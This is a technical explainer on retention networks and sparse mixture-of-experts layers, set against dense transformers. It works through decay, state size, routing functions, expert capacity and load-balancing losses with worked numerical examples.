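# Retention Networks and Sparse Mixture-of-Experts: Training Stability, Inference Behaviour and Interpretability Compared with Dense Transformers

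## Dense transformers and the two changes to them

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a neural network for machine translation, and most current language models descend from it. In a dense transformer, every token attends to all earlier tokens and is processed using all the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The computation per token therefore grows with the length of the text, because of attention, and with the size of the model, because every parameter is used.

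Two other designs each address one of these problems. A retention network (RetNet) replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size. A sparse mixture-of-experts model (MoE) holds many alternative blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them. Both changes also affect how reliably a model trains, how it behaves in use and how far researchers can work out what its parts compute, but these effects are harder to establish than the savings in computing resources.

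### Inside a dense layer

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Each token enters the layer as a vector (a list of 512 numbers in the original model), and each part adds its output to that vector.

The attention half multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label that the layer checks search terms against, and the value is the content that the layer passes on. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to and including itself, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, and applies softmax: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials.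 The results are positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. For a whole text at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

If a query has scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 against three keys, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score were 12 instead, the first value would get more than 99.99 per cent of the weight. Softmax can thus put nearly all the weight on one earlier token among thousands, which matters when a model must repeat a name or a number exactly. A mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity so that the model cannot use the text it is supposed to predict. Dividing by √d_k was an early way to keep training stable. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would otherwise push softmax into regions where the gradients, which are used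 to adjust parameters during training, become extremely small. Their model ran eight such calculations, or heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices.

The feed-forward block is simpler:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the original model, the feed-forward block expands each token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and projects the result back to 512. The block passes no information between tokens, but it holds most of the layer's parameters. *Retentive Network* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which introduced RetNet, gives counts of about 4d² parameters for attention and 8d² for the feed-forward block, where d is the length of a token's vector.

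A model writes one token at a time. No token attends to a later one, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. The software stores them in a key-value cache, and attention rereads the whole cache for each new token. The biggest models in the RetNet paper have 6.7 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A standard transformer of those dimensions stores 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers per token, or half a megabyte at two bytes each, so a single user's text of 8,192 tokens takes up about 4.3 gigabytes. Many recent models let several heads share keys and values, which makes the cache smaller, but it still grows with the text.

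The amount of arithmetic grows even faster. Attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token, which makes 500,500 pairs for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for a text of 10,000. For n tokens represented by vectors of length d, the computation per layer is of order n²·d, against n·d² for a recurrent layer, which carries a summary forward from token to token. Attention therefore takes less computation when n is smaller than d. Vaswani and colleagues noted that this was usually true for sentences in machine translation, but it is not true for a model that reads a whole book.

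How soon the growth slows training depends on the software. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-MoE*, trained a small model on eight GPUs, keeping each step at about 16,000 tokens while increasing the sequence length from 2,000 tokens to 16,000. Throughput fell from about 102,000 tokens a second to 49,000 with a plain implementation of attention, but only from 104,000 to 96,000 with FlashAttention-2, a faster implementation of the same calculation. With retention it stayed near 118,000. FlashAttention-2 avoided most of the slowdown at these lengths, so comparing retention with unoptimised attention overstates retention's speed advantage.

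### One replacement for each half

Retention replaces attention and leaves a feed-forward block in the layer. Instead of a cache, it keeps a state, which is a matrix whose size does not depend on the length of the text. At each new token, the layer multiplies the old state by a decay rate between 0 and 1 and adds the token's contribution. It does not use softmax or need to compare each new query with every stored key. Retention is a form of linear attention, a family of attention-like layers without softmax that can run with a fixed-size state.

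MoE changes the feed-forward half of the layer. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which several parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, replace the single block in a dense layer. A small learned layer, the router, picks a few experts for each token. The model's total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are only those used for a given token. One model in the study has 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones.

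Retention and MoE layers replace different parts of the transformer, so one model can have both. The Linear-MoE models of Sun and colleagues include a version with retention and an MoE layer in the same block, where each token uses eight of 64 experts. But Sun and colleagues observe that most MoE research changes the router or the experts and keeps softmax attention. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, a survey written with the help of the AI tool Codex, likewise gives the classic order of operations as attention, then router, then experts. RetNet and MoE do different jobs. A typical MoE model still has a key-value cache that grows with the text, and a RetNet without experts still uses all its parameters on every token.

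In late 2026, MoE is common among large open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 102 models as of 5 September. About twenty of their names include the number of active parameters as well as the total, and the largest of these models has 770 billion parameters, with 49 billion active. Retention survives mainly through related linear-attention layers in hybrid models, which combine them with some full-attention layers.

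### Stability, inference behaviour and interpretability

Training adjusts a model so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of that probability. Researchers often report it as perplexity, the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction. Perplexity depends on the test text and how the tokenizer splits it, so scores are comparable only when both are the same. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, and few tokens in ordinary prose require an exact copy of something far back, two models can have nearly equal perplexity even if one is much worse at copying.

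Training stability means that a run does not diverge, spike or waste parts of the model. In a diverging run, the loss climbs and does not recover. A loss spike is a sudden jump that may recover or may ruin the run. Waste is harder to see because the loss can stay smooth. An expert that receives few tokens learns little. In the extreme case, called routing collapse, a few experts receive nearly all tokens and the rest stop learning. Published statements about stability vary a good deal in how specific they are. The RetNet paper describes its training as "quite stable", which is useful but much less informative than a count of spikes over repeated runs.

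Inference means using the finished model, and its behaviour covers resource use, recall and repeatability. A fixed-size state saves memory on long texts. An MoE model saves arithmetic, but it still has to keep all its experts in GPU memory, and Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* that moving them adds overhead that depends on the total parameter count. Recall means retrieving an exact item from earlier in the input, such as one number from a long phone book. The Linear-MoE paper cites several studies in which models built only from linear layers did poorly on recall tasks and hybrids did better. One would expect this when a fixed-size matrix has to represent a text of any length.

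Repeatability means that the same request gets the same output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the other requests a server is processing at the same time. In an MoE model, a difference in the last decimal place can also make the router choose a different expert.

Interpretability means that people can find out what the parts of a model compute. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned it as a possible side benefit of attention. They inspected the attention weights and reported that many heads appeared to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences. These weights show which tokens a head drew on, but not what later layers did with the result. When a retention layer uses its state, it merges the earlier tokens into one matrix, so researchers can't inspect a separate entry for each token. In an MoE model, researchers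 can also record the router's choice for every token, but they need experiments to determine whether those choices reveal what an expert does.

### What to hold equal

A dense model and an MoE model cannot easily match on everything. Give them equal total parameters, and the MoE model does less arithmetic per token. Give them equal active parameters, and it takes up more memory. Training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is roughly the arithmetic per token times the number of tokens, so equal compute usually means unequal amounts of text. Li and colleagues trained dense and MoE models of about 6.5 billion total parameters each, with a fifth of the MoE model's parameters active. They measured bits per character, a relative of the loss that counts characters in place of tokens, and here too lower is better:

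| Held equal, besides total parameters | Dense | MoE | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 billion training tokens | 0.4594 | 0.4703 | Dense |
| 2.86 × 10²¹ FLOPs of training compute | 0.4736 | 0.4543 | MoE |

The dense model does better when both models train on the same number of tokens, but it uses more than four times the compute. When compute is equal, the MoE model does better, having trained on 316 billion tokens against the dense model's 68 billion. To remove this advantage in data, Li and colleagues trained the MoE model on the same 68 billion tokens between four and five times, and it still beat the dense model with 0.4590. This result is weaker evidence because the dense model trained on only about ten tokens per parameter, half of the twenty that Li and colleagues treat as sufficient. A smaller dense model might have used the compute better, but the comparison requires equal total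 parameters.

Tian and colleagues drop that rule. They compare how much compute each design needs to reach the same loss, and call the ratio of dense to MoE compute the efficiency leverage. Their MoE model, with 0.85 billion active parameters, slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion after training on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the compute. Someone with ample compute but little memory would still prefer the dense model, because the MoE model stores nearly three times as many parameters.

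Training settings can also bias a comparison. Tian and colleagues found that at large compute budgets, MoE models do best with a much larger batch (the number of tokens per update) and a slightly lower learning rate (the size of the update) than dense models, which they attribute to each expert learning from only part of the batch. Li and colleagues used the same rule for both designs, based on an earlier study. If the two designs do need different settings, a shared rule may put one at a disadvantage, by an amount that would vary between experiments.

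RetNet's total and active parameter counts are the same, which makes its size easier to match. Sun and colleagues gave retention 8d² parameters, twice what attention has, and cut the feed-forward block to 4d² to keep each layer at the transformer's 12d². A difference in perplexity could therefore come from the narrower feed-forward block as well as from retention. Text length matters at least as much. Sun and colleagues trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, where a key-value cache is still modest and a fixed-size state has to discard comparatively little.

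Few developers can afford to train the same large model twice with one part changed. Li warns against reading the published scores of different models as causal comparisons, since training data, token counts, optimisers and later training all differ. The evidence therefore comes in several kinds. Proofs and toy models can show what a mechanism can or cannot do under stated assumptions, which real models may not meet. Controlled experiments can show that one part caused a difference, but usually at a small scale. Developers' training records show what happened at full scale, but often without a second run for comparison, and the developer decides what to publish. Measurements of running models can establish cost, recall and repeatability for one combination of model, software and hardware. Studies of internals can show what a neuron, an expert or a state computes, and are most convincing when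 researchers alter the part and watch the output change. Deployment choices show what developers thought worth paying for, but they reflect a combination of quality, price and the software the developers already had.

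## How a retention network works

A retention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, just as an attention layer does. Call these Qₙ, Kₙ and Vₙ for the nth token, each a row of numbers. Instead of caching the key and the value, the layer multiplies them together and adds the result to its state, Sₙ, after shrinking what the state already held:

Sₙ = γSₙ₋₁ + KₙᵀVₙ

outputₙ = QₙSₙ

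Here γ is the decay rate, and the state starts as a matrix of zeros. The product KₙᵀVₙ is a matrix containing each number in the key multiplied by each number in the value. Each token's matrix has the same dimensions as the state, so adding it does not make the state larger.

### From a recurrence to a weighted sum

After three tokens the state is:

S₃ = γ²K₁ᵀV₁ + γK₂ᵀV₂ + K₃ᵀV₃

Multiplying this by the third query gives terms such as Q₃K₁ᵀ, which is a single number, the same dot product that attention uses as a score. For any token n:

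outputₙ = Σ γⁿ⁻ᵐ (QₙKₘᵀ) Vₘ, summed over m = 1, …, n

Retention, like attention, is a weighted sum of earlier values, but it has no softmax and each weight shrinks with distance. Softmax would rule out the fixed-size state, because the exponential of a dot product can't be split exactly into a finite factor for the query and another for the key. An attention layer therefore has to keep every key until the query arrives, whereas a retention layer can combine the keys and values into a running sum beforehand and multiply it by the query at the end.

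Dropping softmax makes it harder for a retention network to single out one token. Suppose one earlier token has a score of 12 and a thousand others each have a score of 1. Softmax gives the first token 98 per cent of the weight. Without softmax, and ignoring decay, that token gets about 1 per cent. Retention weights can also be negative, and they don't have to add up to 1.

### Three ways to compute the same output

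The recurrence handles one token at a time, which suits text generation but wastes a GPU during training, when the whole text is available at once. For training, the software can stack all the queries, keys and values into matrices and use the parallel form:

Retention(X) = (QKᵀ ⊙ D)V

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The entry of D in row n and column m is γⁿ⁻ᵐ if token m is at or before token n, and zero otherwise, so D applies the decay and hides later tokens in one step.

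A small example, with single numbers in place of vectors, gives the same result either way. Let γ = 0.5, and let three tokens have queries (1, 1, 2), keys (1, 2, 1) and values (3, 1, 2). The recurrent form gives:

| Token | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 3.5 | 1 × 3.5 = 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 × 3.5 + 1 × 2 = 3.75 | 2 × 3.75 = 7.5 |

In the parallel form, the third query has scores of 2, 4 and 2 against the three keys. Multiplying these by the third row of D, which is 0.25, 0.5 and 1, gives weights of 0.5, 2 and 2. The output is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 2, again 7.5.

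The chunkwise form combines the two. The software cuts the text into chunks of B tokens, uses the parallel form inside each chunk and passes a state R from one chunk to the next. The jth token of a chunk gets its parallel-form output plus γʲQⱼR, which brings in everything before the chunk. At the end of the chunk, the software updates the state:

new R = γᴮR + Σ γᴮ⁻ʲKⱼᵀVⱼ, summed over j = 1, …, B

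If the example is split into chunks of two tokens, the state after the first chunk is 3.5. The third token starts the next chunk. Its output is the sum of 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 from the token itself and 0.5 × 2 × 3.5 = 3.5 from the state, which is 7.5 again. The pseudocode in the RetNet paper omits the factor γᴮ⁻ʲ and would give 9 here, so implementations should follow the paper's equation instead.

In the RetNet paper, Sun and colleagues use the parallel and chunkwise forms for training and the recurrent form for generation. The parallel form consists of a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs run efficiently, but its score matrix grows with the square of the text length, as in attention. In the chunkwise form, the work per token depends on the chunk length plus the head dimension, typically 512 + 256 = 768, not the text length. For a text of 8,192 tokens, that is roughly a tenth of the work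 of computing the full score matrix.

The recurrent form is a poor choice for training because it needs too much memory, as well as being slow. According to *Efficient Attention Mechanisms for Large Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose first author also led the RetNet paper, storing a state for every token takes a prohibitive amount of memory on long texts. For the 6.7-billion-parameter RetNet and a text of 2,048 tokens, those states would fill about 275 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The survey describes the chunkwise form as the usual choice for training and for reading a prompt.

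The three forms are equal in exact arithmetic, but they add numbers in different orders, so rounding may make a model trained in one form give slightly different probabilities when it runs in another. The parallel form is also useful for interpretability, because a researcher who has the text can compute QKᵀ ⊙ D to see how much weight each earlier token had, which they can't determine from the state alone.

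### Rotation, gating and normalisation

The recurrence above leaves out position. Sun and colleagues derive retention from a more general version with a full matrix A in place of γ. They diagonalise A, changing coordinates so that it acts on each coordinate separately, and absorb the change of coordinates into the learned matrices for queries and keys. This leaves a complex number γeⁱᶿ for each coordinate. Multiplying by it scales the coordinate by γ, which shrinks it, and rotates it by the angle θ. They then simplify γ to one number per head but keep the separate angles.

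In practice the layer rotates the nth query by nθ and the mth key by mθ. Their dot product then depends on their content and on n − m, the distance between the tokens. If θ were 90 degrees and the query and key were identical before rotation, their dot product would be highest at a distance of zero or four tokens, zero at one token and negative at two. Many transformers use the same technique, called rotary position embedding.

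Rotation seems to matter little once a layer has decay. Qin, Shen and Zhong (2025), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention*, trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters with and without rotation. Rotation lowered the loss from 2.552 to 2.547 with a fixed decay similar to RetNet's, but raised it from 2.545 to 2.553 when training could adjust the decay. Changes this small and in both directions could be noise. Han, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Every Attention Matters*, a report on the Ring-linear hybrid models, found a gain of about 0.004 and kept the rotation. Qin and colleagues attribute the small effect to decay, which already favours nearby tokens and so leaves less for a position signal to add.

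Each layer has several retention heads, and after they have run, the layer normalises their outputs and applies a gate:

Y = GroupNorm(head₁, …, headₕ)

MSR(X) = (swish(XW_G) ⊙ Y)W_O

MSR stands for multi-scale retention, where "multi-scale" refers to the heads' different decay rates. W_G and W_O are learned matrices, and swish(x) is x multiplied by the sigmoid of x, which lies between 0 and 1. Swish leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The gate depends only on the current token, so the layer can let a number from the state through at one token and suppress it at another. The gate also restores some of the non-linearity lost when softmax was removed.

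GroupNorm normalises each head's output separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Separate normalisation is needed because a head with slower decay adds up contributions from more tokens. At the decay rates that Sun and colleagues used, the slowest head's output would vary about four times as much as the fastest head's if the tokens' contributions were independent and similar in size. Retention also needs normalisation to keep its outputs in range because it lacks softmax, which keeps an attention output within the range of the values it averages.

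GroupNorm also ignores scale. Outputs of (7.5, 2.5) and (3.75, 1.25) both become (1, −1). Sun and colleagues use this property to keep intermediate numbers from growing too large for the computer's number format. They rescale at three points:

- they divide QKᵀ by √d, where d is the length of a key;
- they divide each row of D by the square root of its sum;
- they divide each row of the resulting scores by the absolute value of its sum, or by 1 if that is larger.

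Each of these steps multiplies a token's whole output from one head by a single positive number, which GroupNorm then removes. The steps therefore improve numerical precision in the forward pass and the gradients without changing the result. The recurrent form can leave out the row sums.

### What fixed decay does

In RetNet, each head has its own γ, which stays fixed during training and is the same in every layer, although Sun and colleagues at one point call it learned in their survey. The original paper's default formula gives the first head γ = 1 − 1/32 and the second 1 − 1/64, halving the subtracted fraction for each later head. With 16 heads, a token's weight in the slowest-decaying head would take about 727,000 tokens to halve. The paper's language-modelling experiments used a narrower range, from 1 − 1/32 to 1 − 1/512, so that models with different numbers of heads would cover the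 same span.

A token's weight after t more tokens is γᵗ, so it halves every ln 2 / (−ln γ) tokens. For the range in the experiments:

| Distance in tokens | Weight left in the fastest head | Weight left in the slowest head |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 50% | 96% |
| 355 | about 0.001% | 50% |
| 2,048 | about 6 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1.8% |
| 8,192 | about 10⁻¹¹³ | about 10⁻⁷ |

After 8,192 tokens, even the slowest-decaying head keeps only about one ten-millionth of a token's original weight. This is close to the relative precision of a 32-bit floating-point number, so rounding would largely erase the token's contribution if later tokens of similar strength had been added to the same entries of the state. A strong match between query and key can raise a token's weight, but only in proportion to their dot product, which would have to be millions of times larger to offset the decay.

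*SoLA-Vision* (2026), a paper on image models, describes this kind of decay as a window with a soft edge, whose range is the distance at which the weight falls to a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, RetNet's heads have ranges of about 145 to 2,360 tokens. The longest range is only slightly longer than the 2,048-token training texts.

These figures are for a single layer. Across layers, information can move in steps, from an early token to a middle one in one layer and from there to a later token in the next. Two steps of 1,000 tokens shrink the signal exactly as much as one step of 2,000 when both heads have the same γ, but normalisation and the feed-forward block can amplify the signal between the steps. A RetNet with 32 layers can therefore use information from further back than the half-lives suggest, provided that the intermediate layers learn to pass it on.

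A more basic limitation is that the decay rate does not depend on content. If a contract names a party once and then continues for 1,000 tokens of standard clauses, the slowest-decaying head keeps 14 per cent of the name's weight, the same proportion it keeps for a comma beside the name. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) identify this as a weakness in *A Survey of Retentive Network* and suggest decay rates that training or the input can adjust.

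Qin and colleagues tested such changes by training each model on about ten billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. With one decay rate per head, the fixed version reached a loss of 2.552, against 2.550 and 2.529 for two versions whose rate depended on the input. The best input-dependent design used a separate rate for each channel. Removing one learned offset from it pushed the median decay in almost every layer below 0.4 and raised the loss from 2.513 to 2.585. Qin and colleagues conclude that the range of decay rates matters more than whether they depend on the input, and that medians around 0.8 work best. A constant rate of 0.8 would halve a token's weight in about three tokens. However, average loss on short sequences mostly depends on how well a model uses nearby text, so the experiments barely test whether it can keep a name available for thousands of tokens.

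The spread of decay rates across heads also affects the loss. In the Ring-linear models, which use fixed decay too, Han and colleagues replaced a linear spread with a power-law one and lowered the loss by about 0.04, ten times the reduction from rotation.

### How large the state is

In the 6.7-billion-parameter RetNet, each head has keys of 256 numbers and values of 512, so its state is a matrix of 256 × 512. With 16 heads in each of 32 layers:

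32 × 16 × 256 × 512 = 67,108,864 numbers

At two bytes per number, this is about 134 megabytes for each text the model is processing, whatever its length. The key-value cache of the standard transformer described earlier stores 262,144 numbers per token, so it reaches the same size after 256 tokens. For shorter texts, the RetNet uses more memory for context than the transformer does.

Unlike many later models, this transformer does not share keys and values between its heads. The hybrid model described in *MiniMax-01* (2025), which has 456 billion parameters, shares each set among eight heads in its full-attention layers, as does the larger Ring-linear model. Sharing on that scale would make this transformer's cache eight times smaller and move the break-even point to 2,048 tokens. At 8,192 tokens, the state would then be a quarter of the size of the cache, instead of one thirty-second. The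 state's advantage would still grow with length.

The size of the state also depends on how the layer divides its vectors into heads. Sixty-four narrow heads, with keys of 64 numbers and values of 128, would need as many learned parameters as 16 wide ones but only a quarter of the state. Sun and colleagues describe the head dimension as the state's memory capacity, and in a small test narrower heads gave worse perplexity. Narrower heads therefore save memory but make it harder for the layer to distinguish between keys.

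### Retention and its relatives

Several other layers use nearly the same recurrence. They differ mainly in what they do to the old state before adding the new token:

| Layer | State update | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + KₙᵀVₙ | No decay |
| Retention | Sₙ = γSₙ₋₁ + KₙᵀVₙ | Fixed decay per head |
| Mamba-2 | Sₙ = αₙSₙ₋₁ + KₙᵀVₙ | Decay depends on the input, one rate per head |
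| Gated linear attention | Sₙ = Diag(aₙ)Sₙ₋₁ + KₙᵀVₙ | Decay depends on the input, one rate per channel |
| DeltaNet | Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + βₙKₙᵀ(Vₙ − KₙSₙ₋₁) | Overwrites the old value stored under a key |

The name "lightning attention" refers mainly to a fast method of computation, so it does not fit into a single row. In *Various Lengths, Constant Speed*, Qin, Sun and colleagues (2024) split the text into blocks much as the chunkwise form does. Their basic algorithm has no decay, but TransNormerLLM, the model they built around it, adds exponential decay. *MiniMax-01* gives the equations without decay, while Han and colleagues write lightning attention with a fixed λ in place of γ, which makes it the same recurrence as retention. Findings about retention's decay therefore apply to some models with lightning attention but not necessarily to all.

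In Mamba-2 and gated linear attention, a learned function of the current token sets the decay factor, which multiplies the state at each step. In a contract, for example, the layer can learn to keep the factor close to 1 through the standard clauses, so that a name given earlier stays in the state, and to lower it when the subject changes. Gated linear attention sets a separate factor for each channel (a row of the state), so some rows can fade while others last.

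DeltaNet lets a model replace a value already stored under a key. Suppose the model stores the value 3 under a key and later stores 5 under the same key, where the key is again the number 1. When a query looks up that key, plain linear attention returns 3 + 5 = 8. Retention with γ = 0.5, and no tokens between the two writes, returns 1.5 + 5 = 6.5. DeltaNet retrieves the old value before writing and adds only the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled by a learned write strength β. With β = 1, it returns exactly 5. This helps when a text updates a fact, such as the value of a variable in a program.

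Later designs combine decay with overwriting. Raschka's overview of hybrid models compares Gated DeltaNet, which has one decay rate per head, with Kimi Delta Attention, which has one per channel. *HydraHead* (2026) describes a newer layer that controls forgetting and writing separately.

The more elaborate updates are harder to compute in parallel. With retention, the decay between two tokens depends only on their distance, so the software can compute D once and reuse it for every text. With input-dependent decay, the software must multiply the rates across each stretch of text. DeltaNet needs a more complicated chunkwise form because each update depends on the state's current contents. According to the survey by Sun and colleagues, some even more elaborate designs, such as those that treat the state as a small neural network and train it while reading, still lack an explicit chunkwise form.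 They instead update the state once per large batch of tokens.

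## How a sparse mixture-of-experts layer works

In a sparse MoE layer, the router picks k of N experts for each token. Every MoE layer has its own router and experts, so each token is routed again at each one.

### One token's path

The router stores one learned vector eᵢ for each expert. Its dot product with the token's vector u is that expert's score:

xᵢ = u · eᵢ

These vectors make up the entire router. In *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025) trained a model with 3.14 billion parameters, and the routers accounted for 0.018 per cent of them.

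Suppose a token's vector is (1, 2) and the vectors of four experts are (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, −1) and (1, −1). The scores are then 2, 1, 0 and −1, and softmax turns them into 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. With k = 2, the layer runs experts 1 and 2 and skips the other two, which saves half the arithmetic. The output is a weighted sum:

y = Σ gᵢ FFNᵢ(u), summed over the k chosen experts

Many models divide each chosen expert's value by the sum of the chosen experts' values, so that the weights g add up to 1. In this example, the weights become 0.731 and 0.269. If the two experts' outputs were the single numbers 10 and 4, y would be 8.39. As in a dense layer, the model then adds y to the token's vector.

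Some software picks the top k scores first and applies softmax only to those. Li (2025) points out in the master's thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* that this selects the same experts as applying softmax first, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. (This is a different Li from the author of the 2026 survey.)

Softmax also makes the experts compete, because raising one expert's score lowers the others' values. A sigmoid converts each score separately. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the formula from DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, which applies a sigmoid and then divides by the sum over the chosen experts. Its successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), uses the square root of softplus, where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ). This function keeps rising at high scores, whereas a sigmoid levels off at 1. For the example above:

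| Function | Expert 1 (score 2) | Expert 2 (score 1) | Weights after dividing by the sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 8.39 |
| Sigmoid | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 7.28 |
| √softplus | 1.458 | 1.146 | 0.56 and 0.44 | 7.36 |

All three functions rise with the score, so they select the same two experts and differ only in how they weight them.

### From a few large experts to many small ones

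Mixtures of experts date from 1991, but according to Li's survey, the early versions usually ran every expert on every input. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) ran only the k highest-scoring experts on each input. They placed an MoE layer between the layers of a recurrent network and built models of up to 137 billion parameters. Their router added random noise to the scores before picking the top k, so experts just below the cut-off were sometimes chosen.

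*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied MoE to the transformer by replacing every other feed-forward block of a translation model with an MoE layer. It sent each token to at most two experts and scaled the model to 600 billion parameters. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) sent each token to only one expert.

Shazeer and colleagues conjectured that a router needs at least two active experts to learn. The top-k choice has no useful gradient, since a small change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged, so training adjusts the router through the weights g. The Switch design works with one expert because it multiplies that expert's output by its softmax value over all N experts, which still varies with the scores. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* that dividing by the sum of the selected experts' weights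 would make a single weight always equal to 1 and leave the router with no gradient.

These early transformers used large experts, each the size of an ordinary feed-forward block. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two drawbacks of having only eight or 16 experts per layer. Each expert has to cover unrelated kinds of text, and several experts learn the same common knowledge.

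To address the first problem, they split the experts into smaller ones. Choosing two of 16 experts allows 120 combinations. If each expert is split into four and the router picks eight of the resulting 64, the experts' total parameters and arithmetic stay the same, but the number of possible combinations rises to 4,426,165,368. A trained router may use only a small fraction of them.

For the second problem, Dai and colleagues add shared experts, which process every token without going through the router:

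y = Σ FFNⱼ(u) over the shared experts + Σ gᵢ FFNᵢ(u) over the chosen experts

When some experts are shared, the router picks fewer of the others to keep the amount of computation constant. With one shared expert out of 64, it picks seven of the remaining 63. The shared expert can then learn common knowledge so that the others don't each have to.

Current models generally use many small experts, but not all keep a shared one. Li's survey lists Qwen3-235B-A22B with 128 experts per layer, eight of them active and none shared. Kimi K2 has 384 routed experts, also with eight active, and GPT-OSS-120B has 128 with four active. DeepSeek-V4 keeps shared experts, but its first few layers use a fixed rule based on the token's ID, instead of a learned router, to assign experts.

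DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). The hardware savings are proportionally smaller, because small experts mean small matrix multiplications, which use a GPU less efficiently, and a token routed to eight experts may have to travel to more GPUs than one routed to two.

### Capacity and dropped tokens

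Large models spread their experts over many processors. Much of the early software needed to know in advance how many tokens each expert would process, so developers set a limit, the expert capacity. For k = 1:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 64 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can take 20 tokens. If the router assigns them 30, 16, 10 and 8 tokens, the first expert drops ten, while the other three have 26 unused places between them. A dropped token skips the expert and continues to the next layer with its vector unchanged. Raising the factor to 2 would give each expert 32 places and avoid any drops, but half of the 128 places would be empty and still take up memory and computing time.

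Capacity also makes a token's result depend on the other tokens in its batch. The algorithm that Lepikhin and colleagues describe goes through the tokens in order, assigning each to its first-choice expert if there is room, and then does the same for second choices. A token near the end can lose an expert because earlier tokens have filled it, but might keep that expert in another batch.

How much dropping tokens matters is unclear. Fedus and colleagues usually dropped under 1 per cent of tokens and considered low drop rates important for scaling. Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, fine-tuned a model (trained it further on particular tasks) and found that it scored 86.5 on a set of language tests with 10.6 per cent of tokens dropped, against 86.7 with 0.3 per cent. But fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, so this result is weak evidence about dropping tokens while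 the experts are still learning. During pretraining, Zoph and colleagues found that a higher capacity factor lowered the loss slightly.

Software that can handle a different number of tokens for each expert does not need a fixed capacity. The processors still have to wait for the busiest expert to finish before they can start the next layer.

### Routing collapse

At the start of training, the experts' parameters and the router's scores are random. If one expert happens to score slightly higher than the rest on many tokens, it processes those tokens, receives gradients from them and improves. Giving it more weight then lowers the loss more than giving weight to an untrained expert would, so training raises its scores and the router picks it more often. The other experts get few gradients and stay close to their random starting point. Shazeer and colleagues observed this imbalance and called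 it "self-reinforcing".

Omi and colleagues trained models without any balancing method and counted how many experts were active at least once on 77 million tokens of validation text. The number fell early in training. When they added a balancing loss, every expert stayed in use.

Collapse wastes memory on experts that contribute nothing and overloads the processors that hold the heavily used ones. Balancing methods have to prevent it without forcing all experts to be used equally, because some differences in use are helpful. If a third of the training text is code, for example, an expert that specialises in code might reasonably receive more tokens than one that specialises in poetry.

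### A loss that penalises imbalance

The most common remedy adds a second loss to the language-modelling loss. Ideally it would penalise the squares of the experts' shares of the tokens, because the sum of the squares is smallest when the shares are equal. But each share comes from counting discrete choices, so it has no useful gradient. Lepikhin and colleagues therefore replaced one of the two factors in each square with the average softmax value. In the form that Fedus and colleagues use:

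L_balance = α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ, summed over all N experts

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the expert's average softmax value over the batch, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without α, the loss in the four-expert example is 1 when each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, and 4 when one expert gets every token with a probability of 1. When k is more than 1, the formula divides the fractions by k so that they still add up to 1. The worst case is then N/k, because each expert can take at most one of a token's k places.

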